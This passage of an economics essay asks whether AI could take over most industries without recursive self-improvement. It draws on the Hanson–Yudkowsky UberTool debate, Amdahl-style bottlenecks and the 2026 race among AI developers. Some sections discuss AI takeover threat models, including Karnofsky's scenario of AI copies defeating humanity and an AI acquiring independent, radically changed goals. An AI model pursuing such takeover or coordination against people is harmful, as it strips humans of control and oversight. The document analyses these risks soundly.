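Hanson also considered what happens if production teaches people how to make things more cheaply. This feedback loop makes the effect on growth much larger. A fall of less than 4% in the weight of human labour is enough to cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger fall makes growth accelerate without limit. He left the loop out of his main results to keep his estimates conservative.

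Hanson's favourite example of a human-level machine worker is a brain emulation, or upload, which he calls an "em". In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum five months before the UberTool post, he looked for a tool that could revolutionise growth and wrote that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely". In *The Age of Em*, he describes training one emulation to do a job and copying it a million times. He expects cheap emulations to displace people in most jobs, in an economy that might double every few weeks.

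The mechanism is the one in Trammell and Korinek's equation. Hanson explained in *Brain emulation economies*, a 2015 essay for Angle Journal, that returns to capital now diminish because the supply of labour can't grow as fast as capital, but the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could make computers to run them.

Hanson put this scenario to Yudkowsky during the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky replied that emulations would just be people in silicon instead of carbon, and would produce more of the same but faster. He was more sceptical of Hanson's expectation that developers would quickly make emulations cheaper by several orders of magnitude. He argued that anyone who understood an emulated brain well enough to run it a thousand times more efficiently would also understand it well enough to upgrade it.

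This is a good objection to the idea that copying would happen on its own, but a weaker one to the claim that copying would be enough, because computers could also become cheaper while the emulated brains stayed the same.

### Human-level AI in arguments about catastrophe

People who worry about AI have used the same reasoning to argue that it could be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined a single AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and assumed that training it would take far more computing than running it.

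Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that running one copy of the trained system takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. This would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, he thought there might soon be billions of them, with a virtual economy at least as large as the human one. He added that they might also find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, but he did not count this in the 300 million. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, describe the idea as an AI "population explosion".

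The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. An AI that had to reason at length before every decision might need a thousand times as much computing to run, which would reduce the number of copies from 300 million to 300,000. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, calls his conclusion plausible but questions whether it depends on so many copies.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That is 0.2% of the world's five billion people of working age. The combined computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate it would take about seven and a half years to run five billion AI workers. The doubling came from better chips as well as more of them, so this isn't a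 pure case of copying either.

Karnofsky wrote about AIs violently defeating humanity, which would require them to coordinate against people. AI in general could take over most industries without coordination, as rival companies each replaced their own staff.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe closer to this one, with no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no coordinated bid for power. Firms adopt AI because competitors that do so would otherwise undercut them. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing, and the copies work without rest. Governments tax and regulate human labour but place few such burdens on AI. People who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

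Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and Kulveit and colleagues think this share could gradually fall towards zero. In their milder scenario, people live well on investments or government payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He borrows an image from the history of warfare, in which technology opens a door that people may decide not to go through.

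Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt any smooth adoption curve, including the ones in the table above. It does not support the claim that self-improvement is necessary, because voters and trade unions could also resist a self-improving AI. Speed might make a difference, though, because a takeover that lasts 38 years gives opponents much longer to organise than one that lasts ten.

### Getting to human level

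All of these arguments depend on a machine that can already do a person's work, even if only at a very high price. Copying can't supply that ability. A million pocket calculators, for example, couldn't run an accountancy firm. If developers could reach human-level AI only through recursive self-improvement, a takeover by copying would also depend on self-improvement.

Brain emulation would most clearly avoid the need for recursive self-improvement, because an emulation would take its abilities from an existing brain. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and the technology may arrive much later than other kinds of human-level AI.

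Erdil and Barnett expect progress in the current kind of AI to come mainly from more computing power, and they doubt that automated software research could get far without it. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If researchers and experiments were equally hard to substitute for each other in AI research, a self-improvement loop confined to software would stall before it made AI ten times as efficient. This is only an analogy, but if it holds, human-level AI is more likely to come from people buying more chips than from a self-improving program.

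This view is compatible with very different dates. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but still expect an economy that doubles every year or two. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their forecasts show that a person can consistently expect AI as a whole to take over most industries without expecting recursive self-improvement, but the forecasts are not evidence that either will happen.

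Trammell and Korinek instead make a rough estimate from how much data AI needs to learn. The human brain learns new skills from far less data than AI does, and they suppose that the gap is about 10,000-fold. Researchers have been halving the amount of data that AI needs about once a year. Thirteen or fourteen more halvings would close the gap, which suggests human-level learning within one or two decades. The estimate assumes that the trend continues and that learning efficiency is the main thing AI lacks.

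The trend may not continue on human effort alone. AI companies have kept up their pace by adding staff and chips very quickly, and they can't do so indefinitely. Spending on computers and similar equipment was a little under 2% of American GDP in 2024. If it doubled every year while the economy grew slowly, it would reach nearly a fifth of GDP in just over three years. If AI were still well short of human level by then, developers would need cheaper chips or better ideas to keep up the pace, and AI that improves AI might be the only fast source of either.

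Copying might also help before AI can do everything. Millions of copies of an AI that could do research but not plumbing could work on robots that can do plumbing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even if there is no software feedback loop, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly.

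AI systems working as researchers would be inventing machines for other industries, so they could make a takeover of those industries possible without getting better at research. They would first have to become as capable as a good human researcher. If reaching that level required AI's help, a takeover within a few years would depend on some self-improvement at the start. A takeover over several decades would depend on it much less, because human researchers could keep making progress at their own pace.

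## The argument that narrow tools would be enough

A narrow tool, such as a calculator or a program that only reads X-rays, does one kind of task well and can't learn most others. If each of several thousand narrow tools were cheaper than a person at its own task, together they might cover most of the work in most industries, even though none could do a whole job alone. Nobody would then need to develop human-level AI first. The reader who objected to Yudkowsky in 2008 pointed out that the Fifth Generation project did not rely on human-level AI.

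Narrow tools have already taken over a great deal of work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Nearly all of these machines were narrow, like the combine harvester and the spot-welding robot, and the increase took more than 70 years. The figures are rough, because they rely on an AI system to list tasks that businesses needed throughout the period and judge how far each had been automated by a given year. The fixed list also gives little weight to work that people took up during the period. Workers still received about 58% of the sector's income in 2023, so narrow tools can automate most of the tasks on such a list while most of the income still goes to workers.

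### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as a set of services, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft, instead of as an artificial mind. One service can use another, so a program that designs aircraft might call on narrower programs for particular calculations. Companies already divide work this way. A chemical manufacturer employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, and would gain little by merging their daily work into one job.

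People usually think of general intelligence as the ability to learn new things. Drexler assigns that ability to a separate service that builds new tools, so the tools themselves don't need it. A translation program, for example, doesn't have to learn while it works, because developers can replace it with a better one. Building AI also divides into limited tasks, such as devising training methods, searching for network designs and designing chips, and none of these requires a system that can do everything. Drexler assumes that progress in AI will gradually automate every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do.

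He pictures the range of possible tasks as a surface, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a customer wants something that falls in a gap between tiles, a service that develops other services makes a new tile to fill it. The first customer waits and pays for the development. If the request is too unusual for that service, it goes to a broader, slower one that can do research. The collection could eventually do almost anything, although no single program in it could.

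At that point, however, the collection as a whole would be human-level AI. Drexler agrees that the complete set "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". Narrow tools could therefore take over most industries without human-level AI only if the collection were incomplete and people still did whatever the tools couldn't.

### Whether services that build services improve themselves

Drexler writes that automating AI research in this way "amounts to recursive improvement", but that no part of the system improves itself. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a post on the report, Hanson quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who thought Drexler had taken the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement.

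A thousand separate services that improve one another could produce self-sustaining acceleration as well as a single program could, so removing the "self" makes less difference than it seems to. Yudkowsky's multiplier k counts improvements wherever they occur, and UberTool was itself a circle of different tools. If Drexler's services sped up their own development and then took over most industries, recursive self-improvement would have played a part. His argument is a good one against the need for a self-improving *agent*, but not against the need for recursive self-improvement in general.

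A collection of tools could also grow without any such loop. A service might build bookkeeping programs for a hundred countries and be no better at building programs afterwards, because bookkeeping contributes almost nothing to AI research. People would then still have to supply the new ideas, and Drexler expected in 2019 that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. The collection would probably grow slowly, as it did between 1950 and 2023. This supports the view that AI from many suppliers could eventually take over most industries without recursive self-improvement, but it gives much less support to the view that this could happen within a few years.

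### Bottleneck tasks

The main objection to an incomplete collection of narrow tools is that the work it leaves to people may include bottleneck tasks. These are tasks that nobody can automate and that limit how much is gained by automating the others.

Suppose that a surveying firm spends 100 hours on each report. Measuring and drafting take 95 hours, and a site visit that only a person can make takes five. Every report needs both in the same proportions. If a tool makes the measuring and drafting ten times faster, the report takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 hours, and the firm can produce about 6.9 times as many reports with the same staff. If the tool works instantly, each report still takes five hours, so output rises 20 times and no further. In general,

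gain in output = 1 / (p/f + 1 − p)

where p is the share of the work that the tool speeds up and f is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that tools speed up | Gain if it becomes ten times faster | Gain if it becomes infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
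| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

These gains depend on whether the people who used to measure and draft can make site visits. If they can't, and the staff who already made the visits had no spare time, the firm produces no more reports than before, however good the tool is.

Jones and Tonetti allow some substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3, but in their simplest calculations displaced workers do not move to other tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, their formula implies that output would rise only about 3.6-fold. With the same elasticity, output would rise about 72-fold if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining 5% and were as productive as the people already there, assuming people had originally done all the work. Retraining could therefore matter more than further improvements to the tools.

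Smaller collections of tools would achieve much less. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 1% on these assumptions. Jones and Tonetti put all the work that a person could do remotely with a computer at a third of the economy, and infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth.

Bottlenecks also make the range of tasks a tool can do more important than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, it would go four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, 225 times. These figures assume that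 bottlenecks are about as strong as an earlier study estimated for the typical scientific field. That estimate came from differences between human researchers, so it may not hold for machines.

Jones's examples fit the model. AlphaFold, a narrow AI tool that predicts the structures of proteins, is far better than earlier methods. But finding a protein's structure is only one step in designing a drug, and drug design as a whole has not sped up much. Similarly, Jones's computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anywhere near that rate.

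Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in history. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost (here, the growth in output that extra labour and equipment do not explain). The estimate is fragile because it depends on the AI system's judgement of how quickly automation spread. If automation spread half as fast as the system judged, there is almost no evidence that machines improved much faster than people.

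In their simulations of the future, if automation continues roughly as it has, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to this work, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth can't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of these bottlenecks.

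### Output and market share

These calculations all concern how much an economy or a laboratory can produce. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, and Benjamin Jones studies research budgets, so neither model covers how much of a market a firm with better tools could win. What follows is an inference from their arithmetic, not a published result.

Suppose that every firm in an industry spends $100 to serve a customer, and that only one firm acquires tools that remove $70 of this cost, leaving $30 of work for people. By the formula above, the firm can serve at most 3.3 times as many customers for the same money. But it can charge $60 and make a profit of $30 on each sale, while a rival that matched the price would lose $40. Bottleneck tasks limit output but not market share, because every firm has to pay for them and competition depends on the difference in costs.

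The tools in this example do 70% of the work, measured by what that work used to cost. All of the firm's remaining spending could still go on wages, so the firm might look hardly automated in its accounts.

The bottleneck returns when the firm tries to grow. To match the industry's previous output, it needs 30% of the industry's former workforce, or 300,000 people if the industry employed a million. It needs more if lower prices attract new customers. An UberTool that did this in most industries would have to employ nearly a third of their former workers, and no company has ever hired on that scale. It could instead let existing firms keep their staff and charge those firms to use its tools, but it would then depend on firms that had good reason to look for another supplier.

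Other obstacles don't depend on how good the tools are. Hospitals, banks and law firms need licences, and regulators may take years to grant them. Established firms hold medical records or histories of insurance claims that a new tool may need before it works well. They also own buildings and equipment that they have already paid for. If a rival's product costs $100 to make, and $40 of that goes towards a factory it has already built, the rival will keep selling at any price above $60, because closing would not recover the $40. A newcomer with costs of $30 can still drive it out, but one whose tools save only 30% has costs of $70 and can't.

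Rivals may also obtain the same tools. If they do, every firm's costs fall to $30, competition pushes the price towards that level, and no firm takes over the industry. Narrow tools make this more likely, because an accounting firm only has to match the accounting tools, while a company that wants to dominate most industries has to stay ahead in all of them.

### The cost of building and joining the tools

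Whether narrow tools are cheaper to build than a general model depends on how many tasks they must cover. In an invented example, an economy contains 10,000 kinds of task, and a separate tool for each costs $10 million, or $100 billion in total. If a developer can instead train one general model for $20 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 million, the total is $30 billion. At these prices, separate tools are cheaper only for fewer than about 2,200 tasks, and a company that plans to enter most industries would need to automate far more than that.

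Separate tools also have to work together. If a job passes through 20 tools in turn and each one is right 99% of the time, the result is right only about 82% of the time, unless somebody catches the errors. Checking could easily become a new bottleneck task for people. Something also has to decide which tool handles each part of an unfamiliar job. One critic quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?* argued that this requires a broad understanding of the world, which narrow tools lack by definition.

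Drexler's partial answer was that software can represent tasks and tools as lists of numbers, with similar things given similar numbers, and then pick the tool whose numbers are closest to the task's. The online retailer Alibaba was already matching customers with products this way, with billions of items. He added that coordinating a chemical plant requires only a little of what its chemists and accountants know. Both points are reasonable when the tasks are familiar and clearly divided, but less convincing for a job that nobody has divided up before.

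Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson also quotes, expected Drexler's services to arrive first and then lose to more unified systems. In computer vision and language processing, a single network trained on the whole task had already beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts. Hanson thought the critics underestimated how much internal structure large systems need. He compared them to people who had expected capitalism to produce a few gigantic firms.

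Shah's side of the argument has done better on language and office work. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years* that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but large language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this weakened, though not decisively, his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build. He also pointed out that developers still specialise general models by training them further on particular subjects, which makes them cheaper and more reliable.

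More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Benjamin Jones describes how developers in 2025 ranked leading AI models on mathematics problems, software engineering and machine-learning research. One of the tests he discusses, PaperBench, breaks the work of replicating 20 research papers into 8,316 tasks, and the best AI system completed 21% of them. That was far from enough to replace a researcher, but developers did not have to build a separate tool for each task. Claude, which was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, is also a general model.

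Much of the work in an economy consists of odd jobs that are each too rare to repay the cost of a narrow tool, but that a general model can attempt at little extra cost. Jones and Tonetti provide an unintended example. To measure past automation, they considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a general system that can look things up and write reports. Among other things, they asked it how far car makers had automated each of 100 tasks in 1957. No company would have built a narrow tool for that question, because almost nobody needs the answer.

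Specialised systems are still used where the data are unusual and the task is valuable enough to justify the expense. AlphaFold is one example, and Benjamin Jones also mentions GNoME, which searches for new materials. A general model can use such tools when a task requires them, much as a chemist uses a spectrometer. This arrangement keeps Drexler's division of labour, but a general system directs it, so progress towards covering most industries now depends more on how capable general models become than on how many narrow tools people build.

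## The argument that no single owner's tool would take over

Hanson expects machines to do most of the world's work eventually, but he doubts that they will all belong to one owner. In "Friendly Teams", a post of 15 November 2008 in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argued that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective, because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights that usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software demonstrated.

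If Hanson is right, UberTool's secrecy is its main weakness. Its staff would be improving their tools alone while everyone else improved theirs together.

### Thousands of small insights

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave some evidence that innovation mostly comes in small steps. Records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 show fairly smooth progress, and the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total. The few most-cited papers in academic research receive a relatively small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every field. He accepted that AlphaGo, a program that beat champion players of the board game Go, was a jump, but thought it was no bigger than other jumps in 70 years of computing.

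In the same interview, Hanson thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That timeline now looks much too long. By September 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best proprietary models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. But Hanson could still be right about where progress comes from, even if he was wrong about its speed, since many companies can advance quickly together.

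A secretive company could still use what others publish. If the rest of the world makes 1,000 small improvements to a kind of tool each year and publishes them all, while UberTool makes 50 and publishes none, UberTool will have 1,050 improvements to everyone else's 1,000. Yudkowsky said that trade secrets give this kind of slight lead.

UberTool falls behind only if it loses more from secrecy than it gains. It has no customers to report faults, and many published improvements won't fit if its design has diverged from everyone else's. If UberTool can use only 90% of the outside improvements for these reasons, it ends the year with 950. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for tools that improve mainly through use, and weaker for a company that can test its own products thoroughly and keep its designs compatible with other people's.

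Hanson had made a broader version of the argument in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", which he excerpted during the debate. He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Writers imagine self-sufficient space colonies, although hardly anybody wants to build one in Antarctica, which would be easier. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, he wrote, but so are small groups that trade, and those remain far ahead.

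Yudkowsky answered that a typical computer in 2008 did hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialised ones, even though sending data costs almost nothing. He added that this example proved nothing, and it is weaker today. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the recommended setup for running Kimi K3, a large model anyone can download, uses 64 or more AI chips. Most people who want to use a model of that size have to send their requests to somebody else's computers.

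Hanson still held this position in March 2023. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again*, he described what it would take for one small venture's AI to overtake the whole world economy. The venture would have to find a single extremely powerful innovation and stop every rival from using it while the AI grew. The AI would also have to coordinate a suddenly enormous organisation. Hanson accepted that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have followed from one underlying innovation, but he wrote that in each case large parts of the relevant world grew together.

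In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson gives 15 arguments against a sudden takeover by one small team. Hanson says, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) puts the probability of such a scenario at much less than 1%. That figure does not apply directly to UberTool, because the scenario also requires the AI to become an independent agent whose goals change radically. A company could dominate most industries with an obedient tool, so the probability of that could be much higher.

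### Why one competitor pulls ahead

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed 15 factors that affect how far ahead of the others the best product will be. Four matter most for UberTool: lumpy design, information leaks, cumulative advantage and trade between the competitors.

A design is lumpy when its quality depends on a few crucial choices. If quality depends on one choice between two engines, a firm that chooses correctly may be far ahead of one that doesn't. If it depends on 1,000 small choices, and each firm has an even chance of getting each one right, about two-thirds of firms will get between 484 and 516 right, so their products will be almost equally good.

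When information leaks, rivals can copy the best product, which reduces the differences between them. Even the news that something works can help them. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, the writer J. Storrs Hall pointed out that people spent almost nothing on aviation before 1910. Once they realised that aeroplanes worked, the field attracted a lot of money and talent, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. UberTool could keep its methods secret for a while, but it could hardly enter most industries without revealing that it had succeeded.

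Cumulative advantage counts against this argument, because a firm that wins one round gains money, staff or customers that help it win the next. Trade between competitors weakens this effect, because a winner that buys parts from its rivals passes some of its gains on to them.

Hanson used these factors to explain why some great innovations had only one winner and others had many. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry had much less unequal results. He thought this was mainly because information had become easier to copy.

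Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors and suggested more. He cared most about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better AI researcher helps its maker design the next one, unlike a better lawnmower. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

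Recursivity is similar to the multiplier k, but it does not by itself give one competitor a growing lead. Suppose that each round of work makes a company's AI better by a fraction g, and that the company completes n rounds before its rivals manage to copy the first. Its AI is then better than theirs by a factor of

(1 + g)ⁿ

If each round takes a month and improves the AI by 10%, and copying takes three months, the company's AI stays 33% better than its rivals'. If each round takes a week, the company completes 13 rounds in those three months, and its AI stays about 3.5 times as good as theirs. Neither lead keeps growing, because the rivals make the same progress three months later. The lead widens only if the rounds become shorter or more productive, or copying becomes slower.

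Yudkowsky thought that copying between AIs would be slow. In his post of 3 December 2008, he observed that AI programmers could buy data but not what another program had learned from it. If two AIs each saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple, and their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Differences in design would also keep most improvements where they were made, because an AI could rewrite its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code.

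He accepted that AIs might trade some general methods. But he thought that any AI able to understand and install such a method could already do AI research, and that by then one AI would probably have taken off alone.

Hanson replied three days later, in "Shared AI Wins", that new technologies nearly always start out in many forms and later converge. His examples were steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He argued that the AI systems of 2008 were incompatible because their designers cared more about publishing papers than about making products, and that commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards. He added that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

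The AI industry has developed more as Hanson expected on this point. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Anyone with enough chips can run or modify these open-weight models, which are very close to the ready-made learning that Yudkowsky said nobody could buy.

Developers can also train a new model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. This works even when the two models have different internal designs, because the new model learns from ordinary text. Yudkowsky was right that one system can't simply insert another's internal concepts, but this has been a smaller obstacle than he thought.

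These developments do not affect his second reply, which was that even if AIs traded improvements freely, nobody could install them in a human brain. People could therefore fall behind a whole population of AIs advancing together. That would be a takeover by AI in general, which Hanson's argument does not count against.

### How close the leading developers are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine sets of tests into an Intelligence Index covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The developer in first place changed at least five times between January and November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led at the start of the year, with Anthropic and Google close behind, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Anthropic moved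 ahead in early February, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Google did so later that month. Anthropic led again by June, Google by the end of October and Anthropic again in November.

Four news reports give the leader's margin over a rival company's best model: The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* for June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* for July, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) for October, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* for November. The November margin uses the Google model's October score.

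| 2026 | Leader | Score | Closest rival company's model | Score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 65 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60 | 5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | 2 |
| October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | 6 |

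Artificial Analysis occasionally changes the tests, so scores in different rows are not always comparable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 65 in June and 60 in July.

Google's recovery in 2026 is the best evidence against a strong cumulative advantage. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's best model ranked tenth and that the company had still not released the flagship it had promised for June. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first. But Google is one of the richest companies in the world, so its recovery does not show that a smaller company could do the same.

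A lead of a few points may matter more than it appears to. If it lets an AI finish a job without a person checking the result, customers may pay much more for the better model. The index also doesn't measure how cheaply a company could do an industry's work. But it does show that rivals matched each leader's general abilities within months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95.

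On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

Mozilla's estimate of the lag is a little longer, at about 4.4 months. It is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, which Mozilla calculates is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but the trends probably cover too short a period to be reliable. The gap has also not narrowed steadily. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla figures showing that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost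 nothing in February 2025. Their lead then widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models moved ahead.

That history fits a mixture of lumpy design, where one good idea can give its discoverers a real advantage, and leaks, where other developers copy the idea. So far they have copied much of it within months.

According to Mozilla, the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in three years. At that rate, a company 93 days ahead could offer the same ability for roughly 28% less. This would be a useful advantage in selling AI, but it would rarely be enough to drive established firms out of other industries, where AI is only one of many costs and those firms have already paid for their buildings and equipment.

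This lag has been harmless at the current pace, but it could give one owner a very large advantage if progress became much faster. If prices fell ten times as quickly and rivals still took 93 days to catch up, the leader's AI would cost about 96% less than theirs. However, rivals might also learn to copy faster, since they would have better AI to help them.

For this reason, the close race of 2026 is only a partial test of Yudkowsky's idea. The leading developers already use AI in their own research and none has gained a large lead, which is evidence against a strong recursive advantage so far. But Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI in September 2026 was still below the level at which progress would accelerate by itself, so the year's rankings give little information about what would happen above that level.

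### Selling the tool or keeping it

Yudkowsky wrote that UberTool could either give its own people a 10% boost or sell the product and give many other people the same boost. He argued that a company with no realistic hope of overtaking the world has only profits to gain and "may as well join it".

AI developers have mostly chosen to sell to established firms in the industries that an UberTool would try to dominate, rather than compete with them. PYMNTS reports that the trading firm Jump Trading and the hedge fund Balyasny use Claude Fable 5.2, and that Google DeepMind's robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

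Finance is the more revealing case because it should be one of the easiest industries for an UberTool to enter. A company with a much better AI could trade on its own account without building factories or winning many customers. Anthropic may have judged that selling AI to traders was more profitable or less risky than trading. Either judgment would suggest that its lead was modest, though a developer might also avoid trading for legal reasons or to keep its customers' trust.

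A company that keeps a model to itself loses sales to rivals whose models are almost as good, and it needs that income to buy chips. In the week in October when Google took first place in a ranking of AI models' intelligence, OpenAI released a mid-tier model at half the price of its predecessor, PYMNTS reported in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

Developers also depend on one another to reach customers. In February, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google therefore earned money from a competing model, which fits Hanson's point about trade between competitors.

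Developers would have less incentive to sell their AI if their profit margins fell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading developers' margins. They judge two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. But a developer whose rivals had equally good AI would also gain little from keeping its own private, because withholding is most profitable when a company has a large lead and expects to keep it.

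Some developers already hold models back, mostly for other reasons. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. Google gave cyberdefence organisations first access to Gemini 4 Carbon. Governments can also keep a model off the market. In July, the blogger thezvi complained in *AI #175* that the United States had set a precedent for using export controls on models and ordering developers to take them down at 90 minutes' notice.

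A company can restrict a single product for both safety and commercial reasons. Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass requests about certain subjects to an older model. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where the danger is to the public. They also cover distillation, which would help competitors copy the model, so that restriction at least partly protects Anthropic's lead.

The models that developers have not released at all are closer to what Hanson imagined. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached a given score with private models well before they reached it with public ones. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the report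 is correct, the leading companies are further ahead of open-weight models than the public scores suggest, although not necessarily further ahead of each other.

A company that holds a model back for safety can still end up in UberTool's position if its own researchers use the model. For a takeover, the company's motive matters less than whether it limits its own use as well as its customers'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps give up some private advantage, but 14 days is short compared with the three or four months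 that open-weight developers usually need to catch up.

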